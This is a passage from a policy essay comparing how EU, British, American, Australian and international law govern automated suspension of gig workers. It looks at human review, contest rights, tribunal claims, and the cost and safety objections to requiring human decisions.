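The difference between the two groups could grow. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending Article 22 so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The change would weaken one of the best arguments against automatic suspension, that an employee could have reviewed the case first. Article 10(5) would still require a human decision in countries that have transposed the Directive, but drivers elsewhere would have to rely on the weaker Article 22, which gives them a right to human intervention after the decision.

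### Britain, the United States and Australia

Britain kept the test of whether a human took part in the decision and put it into statute. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who assesses this must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. That helps drivers, because fraud detection usually involves profiling, but the act sets no minimum for the reviewer's time, training or evidence. Ministers may specify by regulation which cases do or don't count as meaningful involvement.

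British law also keeps the old incentive, because a platform doesn't have to let drivers contest a decision that has had a meaningful review. Under the EU Directive, a driver can request another review however good the first one was.

Seattle's newer deactivation ordinance, in force since January 2025, covers delivery couriers and other app-based workers, while Washington's state scheme covers Uber and Lyft drivers. A platform normally has to give 14 days' notice before it deactivates someone, except for egregious misconduct. If the worker challenges the decision, the platform must answer within 14 days, and a person with the authority to reinstate the worker must certify the answer. This closes the gap in the EU's contact-person rule, because an agent who can only read out the file cannot certify the answer. Uber and Instacart challenged the ordinance in court, partly on free-speech grounds,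 and a federal judge declined to block it at the outset.

Drivers in New York City still lack comparable protection because the city's law is blocked. Unions want an appeals court to revive it.

Australia relies more on an outside body. Since February 2025, workers who have regularly used a platform for at least six months can bring an unfair deactivation claim to the Fair Work Commission, the national employment tribunal, and have 21 days to apply. The Commission considers whether the platform had a valid reason and followed the process in the government's deactivation code, and it can order the platform to restore the worker's access.

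If Marta could bring such a claim, she would not need to prove that the reviewer had clicked without reading. She could show that her phone had lost its connection, and the platform would have to explain why it still had a valid reason to suspend her permanently. A company that expects to defend its reasons before a tribunal has a strong incentive to look for an innocent explanation beforehand. The EU Directive comes close to this for employees, who keep their rights under national dismissal law. Self-employed couriers get a better procedure, but no general right to be suspended only for a valid reason.

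In June 2026 the International Labour Organization adopted Convention No. 193 on decent work in the platform economy. The convention may lead to an international minimum standard, but it will bind only the countries that ratify it. Human Rights Watch wants EU members to do so.

### Cost, danger and paperwork

Critics can object that human decisions are expensive and that the burden falls hardest on small platforms. The Directive lets governments allow small companies to update their information on working conditions less often, but it offers no similar relief for human decisions. Foodinho imposed about one and a half blocks per active courier in 2022. At that rate, a platform with 300 couriers would have about 440 blocks a year, and deciding them at ten minutes each would take about 74 hours. The main expense is keeping somebody available at times like eleven on a Saturday night. A small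 company could share a trained duty reviewer with others or block fewer accounts, and many routine blocks, such as those for expired documents, can wait for office hours.

Safety is a more serious concern, because a platform may need to suspend a dangerous driver quickly. Article 10(5) requires a human decision, but not a complete investigation or a hearing first. If a passenger reports at three in the morning that a driver threatened her with a knife, an employee who reads the report can suspend the driver within minutes, send brief reasons the same night and investigate in the morning. Uber says its agents already review all consumer reports manually, so the rule should add little delay in such cases.

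Stolen accounts are a better example for the critics. A thief with a courier's password may empty the account's balance before the duty reviewer opens the case. The platform could freeze payouts and ask for a new login, and one can argue that this isn't a decision against the courier because it protects the courier's money. If it does count as a restriction, the Directive is too strict here, and an exception of a few hours would be easier to defend than Italy's 72 hours.

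Ben Green's objection that rules on human oversight protect bad software from criticism also applies to these laws. A platform that complies on paper can show that it trains reviewers, gives written reasons and replies on time, and a court may be more inclined to trust it than in 2021. Its couriers might be worse off than before, because an automated decision would have been plainly illegal.

However, the Directive provides safeguards beyond the reviewer. Workers receive reasons that they can compare with their own records, judges can order disclosure, and the platform must change or abandon software that keeps producing unlawful decisions. These are checks on the institution, as Green wanted, but they come later than in his proposal, because a platform may use its software first and evaluate it within two years. Italian platforms must therefore complete their first evaluation by December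 2028, a year before the Commission has to review how the Directive is working.
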